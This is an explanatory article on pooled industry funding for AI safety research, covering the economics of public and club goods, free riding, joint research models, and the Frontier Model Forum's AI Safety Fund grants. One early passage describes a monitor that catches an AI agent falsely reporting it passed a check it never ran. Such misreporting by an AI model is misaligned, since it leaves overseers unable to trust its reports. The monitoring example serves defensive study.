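# Industry pooled funds and consortia for AI safety research

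## What pooled funding is and what problem it is meant to solve

In pooled funding of AI safety research, several AI companies, most of them competitors, pay into one fund, and a single body gives the money out as research grants. Philanthropies or governments sometimes contribute too. The main example is the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million that dates from October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI paid into it along with philanthropic donors, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. Companies in other industries shared research costs long before that, including the American chip makers in SEMATECH.

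Rival companies do not normally pay for each other's research. The argument for pooled funding in AI safety is that some research would be valuable to the companies as a group, but no single company would benefit enough to pay for it alone, so each waits for the others and the work goes unfunded. How far this is true depends heavily on the research in question.

### Three pieces of safety research

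AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, either because people misuse them or because they behave in ways their makers did not intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, divides the field into development (making trustworthy systems), assessment (finding out how risky a system is) and control (watching a system in use and stepping in).

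A test for dangerous biological knowledge is one example of assessment. Researchers write questions and tasks relevant to making a biological weapon, give them to a model, and score the answers. If the model scores high, the developer knows it needs stronger safeguards before release.

The example from control is a monitor that watches an AI agent for deception. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, such as writing and running software. The monitor is a second program, often also a model, that reads what the agent does and alerts a person if, for example, the agent reports passing a check it never ran.

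In the development example, a researcher finds a change to the training process that makes a model more honest, meaning less likely to assert what it has reason to think false, and publishes the method so that others can repeat it.

### Public goods and club goods

Economists sort goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can keep others from using them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sets out these two properties in a two-by-two grid. A *public good* can be used by one party without leaving less for others, and nobody can keep others from using it; the paper's example is a stable climate. A *club good*, such as a satellite network or an academic journal, can also be shared by many at little or no loss to one another, but its members can keep outsiders out. The other two categories are goods that run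 down with use, such as oil reserves and fish stocks. Research findings do not run down with use, so whether they are public goods or club goods depends almost entirely on whether outsiders can be kept from using them.

Once published, the honesty method is close to a pure public good, because any developer can read and apply it without leaving less for others. It is not entirely pure because applying it takes engineers, computing power and a model to train. But a company may have reasons not to publish. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, in which case publishing the work also helps rivals improve their products.

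The biological test could be a public good or a club good. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) treats a well-designed benchmark, meaning a standard test for comparing models, as a public good once it serves as a public standard, and concludes that the market will supply too few such benchmarks. That fits a test of mathematics or coding better than a test of weapons knowledge, whose full set of questions and answers might help someone who wants to cause harm. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the AI Safety Fund, described plans in its February 2026 *Progress Update* to share tools that would help the wider field but are too sensitive to release publicly. A test held back for safety in this way becomes a club good even without a commercial motive.

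The monitor is the closest to being private property. One company tunes it to its own agents and runs it on its own records, and customers may well pay more for agents that do not deceive them. Still, what the company learns while building it can be useful to others, and the company can share those general lessons while keeping the working monitor to itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a January 2026 brief on chain-of-thought monitorability, meaning how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from the reasoning it writes out.

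So "safety research" includes more than one kind of good. The Singapore Consensus also covers areas where developers may compete and identifies others where they would gain by sharing results widely.

### Free riding and spillovers

A *spillover* is the part of the benefit from one company's research that other companies receive without paying for it. *Free riding* is benefiting from what others pay for without contributing. A simple calculation with invented figures shows how spillovers lead to free riding.

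Suppose the biological test costs $4 million to build and is worth $1.5 million to each of six companies, or $9 million in total. None of them will build it alone, because the builder would lose $2.5 million. If all six split the bill, each pays about $0.67 million and comes out $0.83 million ahead. But if the test will be public, a company that stays out while the other five pay gets the full $1.5 million benefit for free. The pool still works if three companies stay out, since the remaining three would each pay $1.33 million and gain slightly, but it collapses if a fourth does. If only the payers can use the test, staying out is worth nothing and joining is worth $0.83 million, so companies have no reason to stay out. This is why club goods appeal to companies, but it means withholding the result from everyone else who could have used it.

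Blomquist and colleagues describe the same dynamic without the numbers, saying that the benefits of safety are public while the costs fall on the company that pays for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a different reason to expect too little research, which is easily confused with free riding. Many of the harms fall on people other than the developer and its customers, and companies have little reason to spend money preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

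If the test in the example were worth only $0.5 million to each company but would spare the public $20 million of harm, the six companies together would value it at $3 million, less than it costs, and would not buy it however well they cooperated. Pooling company money can correct for benefits that go to other companies, but not for benefits that go to people outside the industry, unless someone else, such as a philanthropist or a government, also pays in or the law makes the companies liable for the harm.

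Nobody has a good estimate of the shortfall in safety investment, and theory does not always predict one. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model selling to several competing firms that build products on it. The provider may invest too little in safety because the other firms do not fully compensate it for the value it creates, but the competing firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit.

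*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) places the problem more narrowly, in exploratory research, where a company must pay large fixed costs up front and much of the benefit goes to others. It leaves open how much of the needed safety research is exploratory and how much is incremental improvement. The case for pooling is weaker for incremental work.

Spillovers also run from outside researchers to AI companies. *Position* (2025) argues that frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) should be required to release small versions of their models. In its account, independent researchers would use them to produce safety tools and test data that developers could then apply to the full-size systems. If that is right, a company that pays for outside research also benefits from it.

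### Additionality

*Additionality* is the amount of research that would not have happened without the fund. It is the most important quantity for judging a pooled fund, and the hardest to observe.

If one of the six companies values the $4 million test at $5 million, it would build the test on its own. Paying for it jointly would then spread the expense among the six without producing any additional research. The political economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues apply his idea to powerful states, but it fits a dominant company just as well. A fund might also add less research than it pays for if a company trims its own safety team after contributing, or if a grantee could have found the same money elsewhere. Additionality could therefore be anywhere from none of a fund's grant total to all of it, or even more if a grant draws new people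 into the field who then stay.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Most of the joint activity among AI companies runs through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced in July 2023. In their joint statement, still available as Google's *Frontier Model Forum* post, the companies promised to work on safety research, best practices and information sharing, with an early focus on a public library of tests for frontier models. In May 2024 the FMF announced that Amazon and Meta were joining.

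Those six are still the members. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, listed them in June 2026 in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Neither SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company belongs, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. No Chinese developer belongs either. These nonmembers can all use whatever the Forum publishes.

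The Frontier Model Forum's entry conditions partly explain why it has few members. According to its *Membership* page, an applicant must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety, have review processes that could delay or suspend a release, and commit to supporting the Forum's safety work financially for at least three years. The Forum's *Our mission* page states that member fees fund the organisation and that representatives of the members make up its operating board. The companies whose products raise the safety questions therefore oversee the body that awards grants to study them.

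### Four arrangements that people often confuse

In one sentence of testimony, Meserole credits the FMF with an information-sharing mechanism, more than $10 million in research funding, and new practices and standards. Evidence about one of these activities is often poor evidence about another.

A **pooled grant fund** uses money from companies to pay outside researchers for new work, and the results are usually public. The AI Safety Fund is one example.

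In a **research consortium**, member companies carry out or commission research through a joint organisation and share the results among themselves. SEMATECH is the best-known case. Members are much more closely involved in the research than donors to a grant fund. They can steer it towards their own problems and absorb its results, but they may have to show each other more of their technology.

Members of an **information-sharing agreement** pass on what they already know and need not fund any research. All members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed one in March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says it covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Only members receive the information, which makes it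 a club good in the strict sense. The boundary with research is a little blurred, because by February 2026 the Forum had also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets for biological and cyber risks. It also planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership.

A **standards body** writes rules for how companies should test, report or build. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports that the body would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but its enforcement powers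 remain unsettled. Standards bodies can also be large and have main aims other than safety. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards that let AI agents work together, counted 305 members in October. Standards bodies use research and may create demand for it, but funding it is not their main purpose.

The FMF's biological work shows how the four arrangements can all involve the same test, though only funds and consortia exist to pay for inventing it. A fund can pay a university group to invent a test for dangerous biological knowledge, a consortium can build it in a joint laboratory, an information-sharing agreement can let companies share the results, and a standards body can require every member to run it.

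### The question, and what could answer it

The question about pooled funds and consortia is whether joint funding produces safety research that would not otherwise be done, and how much it weakens competition and researchers' independence. Rivals who meet to discuss research may also coordinate on other things, which is why antitrust law limits what they can do together. Researchers funded by the companies may avoid questions or findings that the companies would dislike.

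Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of this question. Economic theory can identify the conditions under which companies gain by paying together, but not whether six particular AI developers meet them. The record of the AI funds shows who got how much and for what, but without a comparison group it is weak evidence of whether the funds added to what would have happened anyway. Statistical studies of older consortia do have comparisons, either between members and non-members or between the same firms before and after joining, but they cover chips and other products where the main aim was commercial. Case histories from nuclear power, motor vehicles, gas and tobacco can show how a joint research body succeeds or fails, but not how often. The most direct evidence on independence comes from research comparing company-funded studies with others on the same subject. Statutes and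 court decisions determine what the companies may lawfully do. The testimony in the 2026 dispute over an antitrust exemption records what interested parties say is holding them back, and some of them would make the same claims even if they were false.

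## Economic theory of when companies gain by paying together

The biological test in the earlier example had a fixed price, so the six companies only had to decide whether to buy it. Research budgets can usually be any size, and how much a company contributes depends on what it gains when its rivals benefit too. Public-goods theory covers who pays for something that everyone values. The theory of research joint ventures also accounts for competition between the companies, which means that one company's research may help or hurt another.

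### How much research a group should pay for

In 1954, Paul Samuelson published the standard rule for how much of a public good to provide. His paper drew strong criticism but started a large body of research, according to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009). Samuelson traced the idea to Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers of the preceding 75 years. With an ordinary good, such as a computer chip, each buyer keeps buying until one more chip is worth no more to that buyer than its price. With a public good, everybody uses the same unit, so its total value is the sum of its value to each user. The best amount is therefore the one at which the marginal benefits to all users add up to the cost of one more unit.

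An invented example shows how far companies can fall short of this. Suppose four AI labs can all use the same safety research, which costs $1 million per unit. If the labs fund G units in total, each lab gets a benefit worth 8√G million dollars. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and once the labs have funded G units, one more is worth about 4/√G million dollars to each lab.

A lab acting alone pays for another unit of research only while its own benefit, 4/√G, is greater than the cost, 1. Funding therefore stops when the total, G, reaches 16, whichever labs have paid. No lab would buy a seventeenth unit alone, although it would be worth almost $1 million to each of the four.

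If the labs pool their money and choose G for the group, their combined benefit is 32√G and the marginal benefit is 16/√G. The marginal benefit equals 1 at G = 256, which is sixteen times as much research as when they act alone. Each lab pays $64 million and gets a benefit of $128 million, for a net gain of $64 million, compared with $28 million when the labs acted alone and split the 16 units evenly.

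People outside the four labs also benefit from safer AI. If they value the research at 48√G, the total benefit is 80√G, and Samuelson's condition gives G = 1,600. Even if none of the four labs free rides, their pool funds less than a sixth of that amount.

| Arrangement | Units funded | Net benefit to the four labs ($ million) | Net benefit to everyone ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each lab acts alone | 16 | 112 | 304 |
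| Pool of all four | 256 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Best for society, labs paying | 1,600 | −320 | 1,600 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumption that each lab's benefit grows with the square root of G. If it grew with the logarithm of G instead, pooling would multiply research by four rather than sixteen. Nobody knows which curve better describes safety research, or whether any smooth curve does.

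### Why small groups do better, and why they still leak

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson argued that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing the amount of a shared good that would be best for its members. In the example, the best amount for a group of ten such labs would be 1,600 units, but labs acting alone would still stop at 16. By this reasoning, joint funding is relatively promising in an industry with only a handful of frontier developers.

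In the groups that Olson called "privileged", a large member pays for the small ones. If one of the four labs has a benefit of 16√G and the others stay at 8√G, the large lab will fund 64 units by itself. At that point one more unit is worth only half its cost to each of the others, so they pay nothing. All four labs end up with the same net benefit, $64 million, but only the large one has paid. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of this literature by Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2019), reports a more extreme version, proved by James Andreoni in 1988, in which only the richest contributes when there are many potential contributors.

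Members of a pool can also have a reason to leave when they are all equal. Suppose one of the four original labs leaves, and the other three fund the amount that is best for the three of them, which is 144 units. If the results are public, the lab that left gets a benefit of $96 million for nothing, compared with $64 million net as a member. A second lab then has the same incentive to leave. Labs stop leaving when two remain, funding 64 units between them, because neither can do better by leaving.

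That calculation treats leaving as a single decision. Labs that deal with one another every year can hold a pool together by threatening to end it. A lab that withholds its $64 million while the other three still pay gains about $47 million that year. If the others then give up on the pool, it loses $36 million in each later year. Staying is better unless the lab values a dollar of benefit next year at less than about 57 cents today. Most companies are more patient than that, but a company that expects the next year or two to settle who leads the industry might not be. The three-year financial commitment that the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members helps because it delays when they can leave.

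### Clubs

Excluding outsiders is the other way to stop members from leaving. James Buchanan published his theory of clubs in 1965. In the chapter *Pure and Impure Public Goods*, now on Econlib, he called the orthodox idea of a pure public good highly restrictive. Most shared goods get crowded. Each new member of a swimming club reduces the others' share of the costs but makes the pool more crowded, so the club should stop admitting people when the crowding outweighs the saving.

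One lab's use of a research finding does not make it less useful to the others. In the four-lab example, each member of a pool of n labs nets $16 million times n, so each new member adds $16 million to every existing member's gain. By that calculation, the club should admit every lab that will pay. But competition and secrecy limit the size of a research club. If admitting another lab would cost each existing member more than $16 million, through a smaller lead over rivals or the risk of leaks, the members will keep it out.

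Excluding non-members from the results gives labs a strong reason to stay in the club. A lab that leaves has to fund its own 16 units and nets $16 million, a quarter of what it netted as a member. The effect of exclusion on everyone else depends on how they benefit from the research. If outsiders gain only by using the results themselves, as a small developer would with a published method for training honest models, then a closed club of four produces a net benefit of $256 million, all of it to members. That is less than the $304 million from just 16 units that everybody can use. But if outsiders gain because the four labs' own models are safer, the closed club still delivers the full $1,024 million. A test for dangerous biological knowledge mostly benefits outsiders in this second way, at least as long as the members build all the models worth testing.

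### When the companies also compete

The discussion so far has assumed that a lab loses no business when a rival makes progress. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) adds competition, and most later theory of joint research starts from its model. Two firms that make the same product first choose how much research to do, then how much to produce. The price is a − bQ, where Q is their total output. Firm i's cost of making one unit is A − xᵢ − βxⱼ, where xᵢ is its own research and xⱼ is its rival's. The spillover β, between 0 and 1, is the share of one firm's cost saving that the other gets without paying. Research of amount x costs γx²/2, so each additional unit of research costs more than the last.

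The way to solve the model is backwards, from production to research. Each firm picks the output that maximises its own profit given the other's output, which leads to

qᵢ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3b

The term in xⱼ captures two opposing effects of a rival's research on firm i. The research slightly lowers firm i's costs, which raises its output, but it also lowers the rival's own costs, which takes sales away from firm i. These effects cancel at β = ½. A firm's research helps its rival on balance when β is higher and harms it when β is lower.

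Firm i's profit is bqᵢ² − γxᵢ²/2. A firm choosing separately does research until the last bit adds as much to its own profit as it costs. The firms are identical, so both choose the same x, and the condition becomes (2 − β)[(a − A) + (1 + β)x] = 4.5bγx. Solving for x gives

x (separate) = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Firms that set research jointly but still compete in sales maximise the sum of their profits. Each now also counts the effect of its research on the other, which is the 2β − 1 from the output formula. Since (2 − β) + (2β − 1) = 1 + β, the result is

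x (joint) = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

Joint choice raises research exactly when 1 + β > 2 − β, that is, when β is above one half. The table gives results for a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2. It also includes the case where the firms collude on both research and sales, and the best outcome for society. That last outcome requires A to be at least about 43, because otherwise there would not be enough cost to cut.

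| Arrangement | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate research, separate sales | 1.75 | 8.8 | 2.63 | 8.8 |
| Joint research, separate sales | 3.13 | 10.4 | 1.59 | 7.9 |
| Joint research, joint sales | 3.78 | 8.4 | 1.83 | 6.1 |
| Best for society | 23.7 | 52.6 | 4.69 | 15.6 |

When spillovers are large (β = 0.8), firms that choose their research levels jointly do 78% more research than firms that choose separately, and customers get more output. When spillovers are small (β = 0.2), joint choice cuts research by 40%, and customers get less. Cooperation raises each firm's profit in both cases, from 16.2 to 17.4 with large spillovers and from 12.3 to 13.2 with small ones. In the small-spillover case, the firms earn more because they have agreed to stop outdoing each other. Companies' desire to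 do research together is therefore no evidence that they will do more of it.

Firms that also collude on sales do more research than firms that cooperate on research alone, because they keep more of the gain, but they produce less. Letting rivals meet risks this kind of collusion. Hinloopen (1998), in *Strategic R&D Cooperatives*, extended the model to many firms and found that they always want to collude at as many stages as the law allows.

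### How far the one-half rule travels

The threshold of one half applies to firms that sell identical products and compete by choosing quantities. Hinloopen's version adds a parameter θ for how similar the products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When firms compete on quantity, the threshold is θ/2 however many firms there are, so at θ = 0.5 joint choice raises research once the spillover exceeds 0.25. When firms compete on price, the threshold is higher and depends on the number of firms. At θ = 0.5, it is 0.29 with two firms and 0.32 with six. As products become almost identical, the price-competition threshold approaches 1, and joint choice almost always means less research.

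*An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986) examines firms that agree beforehand to share a project's costs and results. According to notes on the paper, if the firms compete fiercely on price in the market where they will use the results, the gain goes to customers and the firms have no incentive to innovate together. This problem does not arise when the firms use the results in other markets.

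The spillover also depends on what the firms study and how they organise. In an erratum published under the same title, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected the ranking of outcomes for small spillovers and argued that generic, early-stage research leaks more than work on a specific product. They added that members of a joint agreement learn more from one another than separate firms do, and that β = 1 when members share an integrated laboratory and use all its findings.

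*Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* (Amir, 2000) argues that the 1988 model is questionable when spillovers are large, because research then has increasing returns across the two firms. If each firm spends γx²/2, each gets a cost saving of (1 + β)x. A single laboratory with both firms' budgets would get only about 1.41x. For any β above 0.41, then, two half-funded laboratories beat one fully funded one, which is an odd thing to assume about research in general. The case for cooperation rests on large spillovers, so the size of the gains the model predicts there deserves little trust. The direction of the result is more robust, and Hinloopen notes that many later studies confirmed it.

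The bigger difficulty in applying the model to safety research is that x stands for cheaper production. Some safety research does cut costs, for instance a monitor that replaces human checking. But much of it raises them, as when a test finds a dangerous ability and leads to more safeguards and perhaps a delayed release. The model also omits harm to third parties, the people whom the 48√G stood for, because its "best for society" counts only the firms and their customers.

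Safety research can also affect rivals in ways the model leaves out. If a serious accident at one lab would bring strict regulation or a loss of public trust for all of them, research that makes a rival less accident-prone helps every lab and takes sales from none. This resembles the case of unrelated products, in which the threshold falls to zero and joint funding raises research at any level of spillover. Research on reliability that customers notice and pay for is much closer to the original model. One lab's better monitor takes business from the others, the working details leak slowly, and the labs' joint budget could easily be smaller than their separate budgets combined. Unlike real labs, labs in the model also absorb a rival's findings without effort and know in advance what their research will achieve.

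### Sharing results as well as budgets

In the 1988 model, cooperating firms coordinate how much research they do but share no extra information. In 1992, Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang treated coordinating research and sharing results as separate choices. In their terms, which Hinloopen adopts, firms in a *research cartel* set research budgets jointly and leave β unchanged. Firms in a *research joint venture* share all results, which makes β equal to 1, but each still sets its own budget. Firms in a *joint venture cartel* set budgets jointly and share all results.

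In the running example, separate firms with β = 0.2 each do 2.63 units of research. If they agree to share everything but keep separate budgets, each cuts its research to 1.43, because whatever it finds now helps its rival just as much. Each firm's total cost saving, from its own and its rival's work, falls from 3.16 to 2.86. If they share everything and also set budgets jointly, research rises to 4.0 per firm and the cost saving to 8.0. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, restate the general finding that full sharing with joint budgets gives lower prices and higher profits than sharing alone, joint budgets alone, or no cooperation. They went on to question whether a single industry-wide venture is the best arrangement.

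Hinloopen found an exception when firms compete on price. If their products are nearly identical and little of their research leaked to rivals before the agreement, firms can do more research separately than in a joint venture cartel.

A pooled grant fund with public results is roughly a joint venture cartel that also shares its findings with non-members. An information-sharing agreement without a common budget is closer to the plain joint venture, which lowered research in the example. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement does not necessarily reduce safety work, because warnings about jailbreaks or attempted break-ins are partly by-products of running a service, and a company will find many of them whether or not it shares them. Sharing is more likely to reduce deliberate research, such as building evaluation datasets, because a member could reasonably wait for someone else to do it.

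### Gifts that displace members' own spending

A philanthropic gift to the AI Safety Fund may replace company spending instead of adding to it, as it does in the four-lab example. When the labs act separately, they fund 16 units. If a foundation gives $10 million, the labs pay for only the other six units and the total stays at 16. Only a gift above $16 million raises the total, and then only by the excess. In a well-run pool, the $10 million lowers the members' bill from $256 million to $246 million and likewise buys no extra research.

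*On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the general theory, extending an earlier result by Peter Warr. *Guest editor's introduction* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) describes its conclusions as startling at the time. One is that a lump-sum tax on givers, spent on the public good, crowds out their own gifts dollar for dollar. A giver cares about the total amount of the good and about how much money it has left. If the government takes $1 million from a company and spends it on the research, the company can restore both by giving $1 million less. Shifting money between givers also leaves the total unchanged, as long as no giver loses more than it was giving, a condition that Ley (1996) illustrates with diagrams in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*.

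A foundation's gift differs from a tax on givers because it leaves the companies better off. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* derive how much a single contributor cuts its own giving when an outsider also gives. The cut is normally smaller than the gift, because the contributor spends some of its gain on the public good. The contributor cuts its giving by the full amount of the gift if an extra dollar is worth the same to it however much money it has. The four-lab example makes that assumption, which seems reasonable for a company whose research budget is much larger than the sums involved.

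Full displacement is still a limiting case because people may value the act of giving ("warm glow") or benefit more from their own contribution than from someone else's, as University of Pisa's *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) outlines. Similarly, a company can point to its own payment when talking to regulators or recruits, and it can steer its money towards problems that its engineers have. A foundation's donation gives the company neither benefit. According to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*, displacement can also be less than, equal to or more than one for one when contributors' incomes are private information.

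A pool might also make members' own work more productive. *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D* models firms that do both joint and private research. In the model, sharing information within the joint project also adds to private research, and the two kinds of research reinforce each other. Joint work makes up 20% to 80% of the total, with a higher share where spillovers are larger.

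A donation displaces company money only when the companies would have funded the research themselves. They don't fund research that protects outsiders but has no value to them, so donors can support it without displacing any company money.

### Matching, thresholds and levies

A donor can get more from the same money by making it conditional on what the companies do. Suppose the foundation adds a dollar for every dollar a lab gives. A $1 million unit now costs the lab $0.5 million, so the labs keep giving until 4/√G equals one half, at G = 64. Together the labs pay $32 million, and the foundation pays the other $32 million. If the foundation had given its $32 million unconditionally, the labs would have given nothing and the total would have been $32 million.

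The labs can also match each other's contributions. If each promises to add a dollar for every dollar that any other lab gives, a dollar from one lab funds four dollars of research, and the labs fund the full 256 units. Faias and colleagues credit Hal Varian with showing that two contributors can both gain by subsidising each other. They also cite a 2019 result by Liu that small matching grants benefit everyone if everyone contributes.

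Matching fails to raise total funding if the matching money will go to the same research anyway. Notes from the University of Pisa model a government that taxes households, subsidises their gifts and spends the rest on the public good. The subsidy rate drops out of the equations, because each extra dollar of subsidy is a dollar less of direct spending. A foundation that offers a match and then donates the unclaimed part has the same problem, so it must be willing to keep the unclaimed money for the match to work.

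Threshold schemes also work only if the labs stick to the rule. Each lab pledges $64 million, and the money is spent only if all four pledge. A lab that refuses makes the whole pool fail and gets at most $32 million net, compared with $64 million if it joins, so it joins. The threshold has to be all four. If three pledges were enough, each lab would prefer to be the one that stays out, with a benefit of about $111 million from the 192 units that the others bought. The rule also has to be binding. If one lab refused, the other three would still gain by going ahead with a smaller pool, and a lab that expected them to do so would refuse to pledge. Even a binding rule can't guarantee that the pool forms, because a lab that expects another to refuse loses nothing by refusing too.

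A compulsory levy avoids these problems because nobody can stay out, even when the results are public. The American gas industry paid for joint research this way. A levy of $64 million per lab would reproduce the perfect pool, but a small levy might not increase total funding. If the law took $2 million from each lab for the research, the labs would cut their combined voluntary payments from $16 million to $8 million, and total funding would stay at $16 million.

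A levy can also fund more research than the labs would choose to fund themselves. To fund the 1,600 units that are best for society, each lab would have to pay $400 million for a benefit of $320 million. No industry body would vote for that, so a government would have to compel payment or taxpayers would have to cover part of the cost. Whoever sets the levy must know roughly what the research is worth, and the companies hold most of that information.

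### What data could test

Economists developed this theory much faster than they checked it. Branstetter and Sakakibara wrote that little had been done to systematically test its predictions about consortia against data.

The theory's most direct prediction is that companies should do more research after joining a consortium if the work is generic and leaks easily, and less if it is close to their products. The increase should be larger when members sell different things. Researchers can test this by comparing members with similar non-members, as Irwin and Klenow did with chip makers' research spending. But a test needs to measure results as well as spending because, as Hinloopen points out, members who stop duplicating each other's experiments may spend less and still learn as much.

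If a philanthropic gift to a pool displaces company spending, members' accounts should show less spending on the same subjects after the gift, but no drop in spending on unrelated subjects. Testing this for AI safety would require companies to report safety budgets by subject and year.

Under the simple theory, pools that publish everything should have few payers, with the largest company covering most of the bill, and closed pools should attract more members and more money per member. The theory would not explain a fund that publishes its results and still keeps all its payers. The companies in such a fund probably value the credit, fear regulation, or consider the sums too small to be worth avoiding.

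The size of a pool alone is very weak evidence of whether its members are free riding. Four labs that free ride on one another will fund 16 units of research when they would gain from funding 256, but four labs that cooperate perfectly and value the research a quarter as much will also fund 16.

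## The record of the AI Safety Fund

In 2023 the four founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. That October, the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* described the AI Safety Fund as an important part of fulfilling that commitment. The commitment may partly explain why rivals paid into a pool whose results others could use.

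The fund would mainly pay for new model evaluations and new ways of red teaming, which the Forum defines as structured probing of an AI system for harmful abilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. Grants would go to independent researchers at universities, research institutes and startups anywhere in the world. The companies chose the Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit consultancy that specialised in convening groups and resolving conflicts, to run the fund. An advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience would support Meridian. The companies did not name the members in the announcement or say how many seats each group would have, so readers cannot tell from it how much influence the companies' own experts would have.

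### Who paid

The Forum named eight donors: its four founding companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its later pages list Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, instead of Schmidt.

The Forum gave only the total at the launch, but tax records show two of the payments. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which covers its nonprofit arm, lists $1 million for the fund, paid to Meridian Prime, the Meridian affiliate that administered it. Cause IQ's *Meridian Prime*, a profile compiled from US tax data, lists another $1 million for the fund from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. At least $8 million therefore came from the other six donors or from further payments by these two. Eight equal shares of $10 million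 would be $1.25 million each, so the contributions may have been fairly even, but one company could also have provided most of the money.

OpenAI's return also shows that it was willing to pay for some outside safety research without pooling money with its rivals. In the same year, its nonprofit gave about $2.3 million, more than twice its recorded payment to the fund, directly to Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Princeton, Cornell and the research group EleutherAI. The money was for "superalignment" research, OpenAI's term for work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. This is different from testing for dangerous capabilities, which OpenAI might not have paid for alone. OpenAI has since put £5.6 million into the British government's £27 million Alignment Project, according to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

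The Frontier Model Forum lists only its four founding companies as industry donors to the fund. If that list is complete, the other two members, Amazon and Meta, can use the results without having paid into the pool. Timing is a simpler explanation for this than free riding, since both companies joined after the donors had made their commitments. Both also pay membership fees to the Forum.

### An invited round and an open round

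At the launch, the Forum expected to issue a call for proposals within a few months, but the first grants went to invited researchers. Meridian announced them in April 2024, in a statement carried by the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The recipients were to develop new methods for evaluating frontier models, including red teaming and benchmarks. Meridian didn't give names or amounts, but promised to publish the names in July and to post the research outcomes on the fund's website.

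Projects had to study deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models. This made the research easier for outsiders, who could use the same products as everyone else. It also meant the fund was not paying anyone to examine a model before release, when a developer can still delay it. But developers could use the resulting tests on later models before releasing them.

The AI Safety Fund issued its first open calls in November 2024, thirteen months after its launch. In the biosecurity request for proposals (AI Safety Fund, *RFP*, 2024), Meridian offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. It wanted tests of whether models could help people acquire dangerous viruses, hide the making of a weapon from laboratories and suppliers, or use specialised biological design software. It also invited work on removing dangerous knowledge from models and on making safeguards hard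 to remove from models whose weights anyone can download.

The cybersecurity call, a separate AI Safety Fund *RFP* (2024), had the same financial terms. It covered tests of whether models could find and exploit new software flaws, studies of phishing and other manipulation, and forecasts of how AI would change the number of attacks. Meridian also asked for "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. It wanted representative participants and proper comparison groups, because people with an AI model might do better than people with no help but no better than people with internet access or an expert coach.

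Meridian planned to fund eight to ten projects across those two calls, which closed on 20 January 2025. A third AI Safety Fund *RFP* (2024) opened in December, closed on 31 January, and offered up to $500,000 per project. It covered AI agents, including ways to verify an agent's identity and detect tampering. It also covered methods for authenticating synthetic media, such as watermarks in AI-generated images.

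Reviewers judged proposals on feasibility, likely effect on safety, relevance to frontier models, ethics, plans for peer feedback, the team's qualifications, contribution to diversity in the field, and how openly the team would share its results. Meridian preferred open-source release but allowed restricted access where publication could cause harm. It told applicants that the fund was independent of its donors and that critical views of them would not rule out an award. A conflict-of-interest policy applied to all applicants.

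In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who had received a total of more than $5 million. The average grant was therefore at least about $455,000, and fewer than 11% of proposals succeeded. The announcement did not give the individual amounts.

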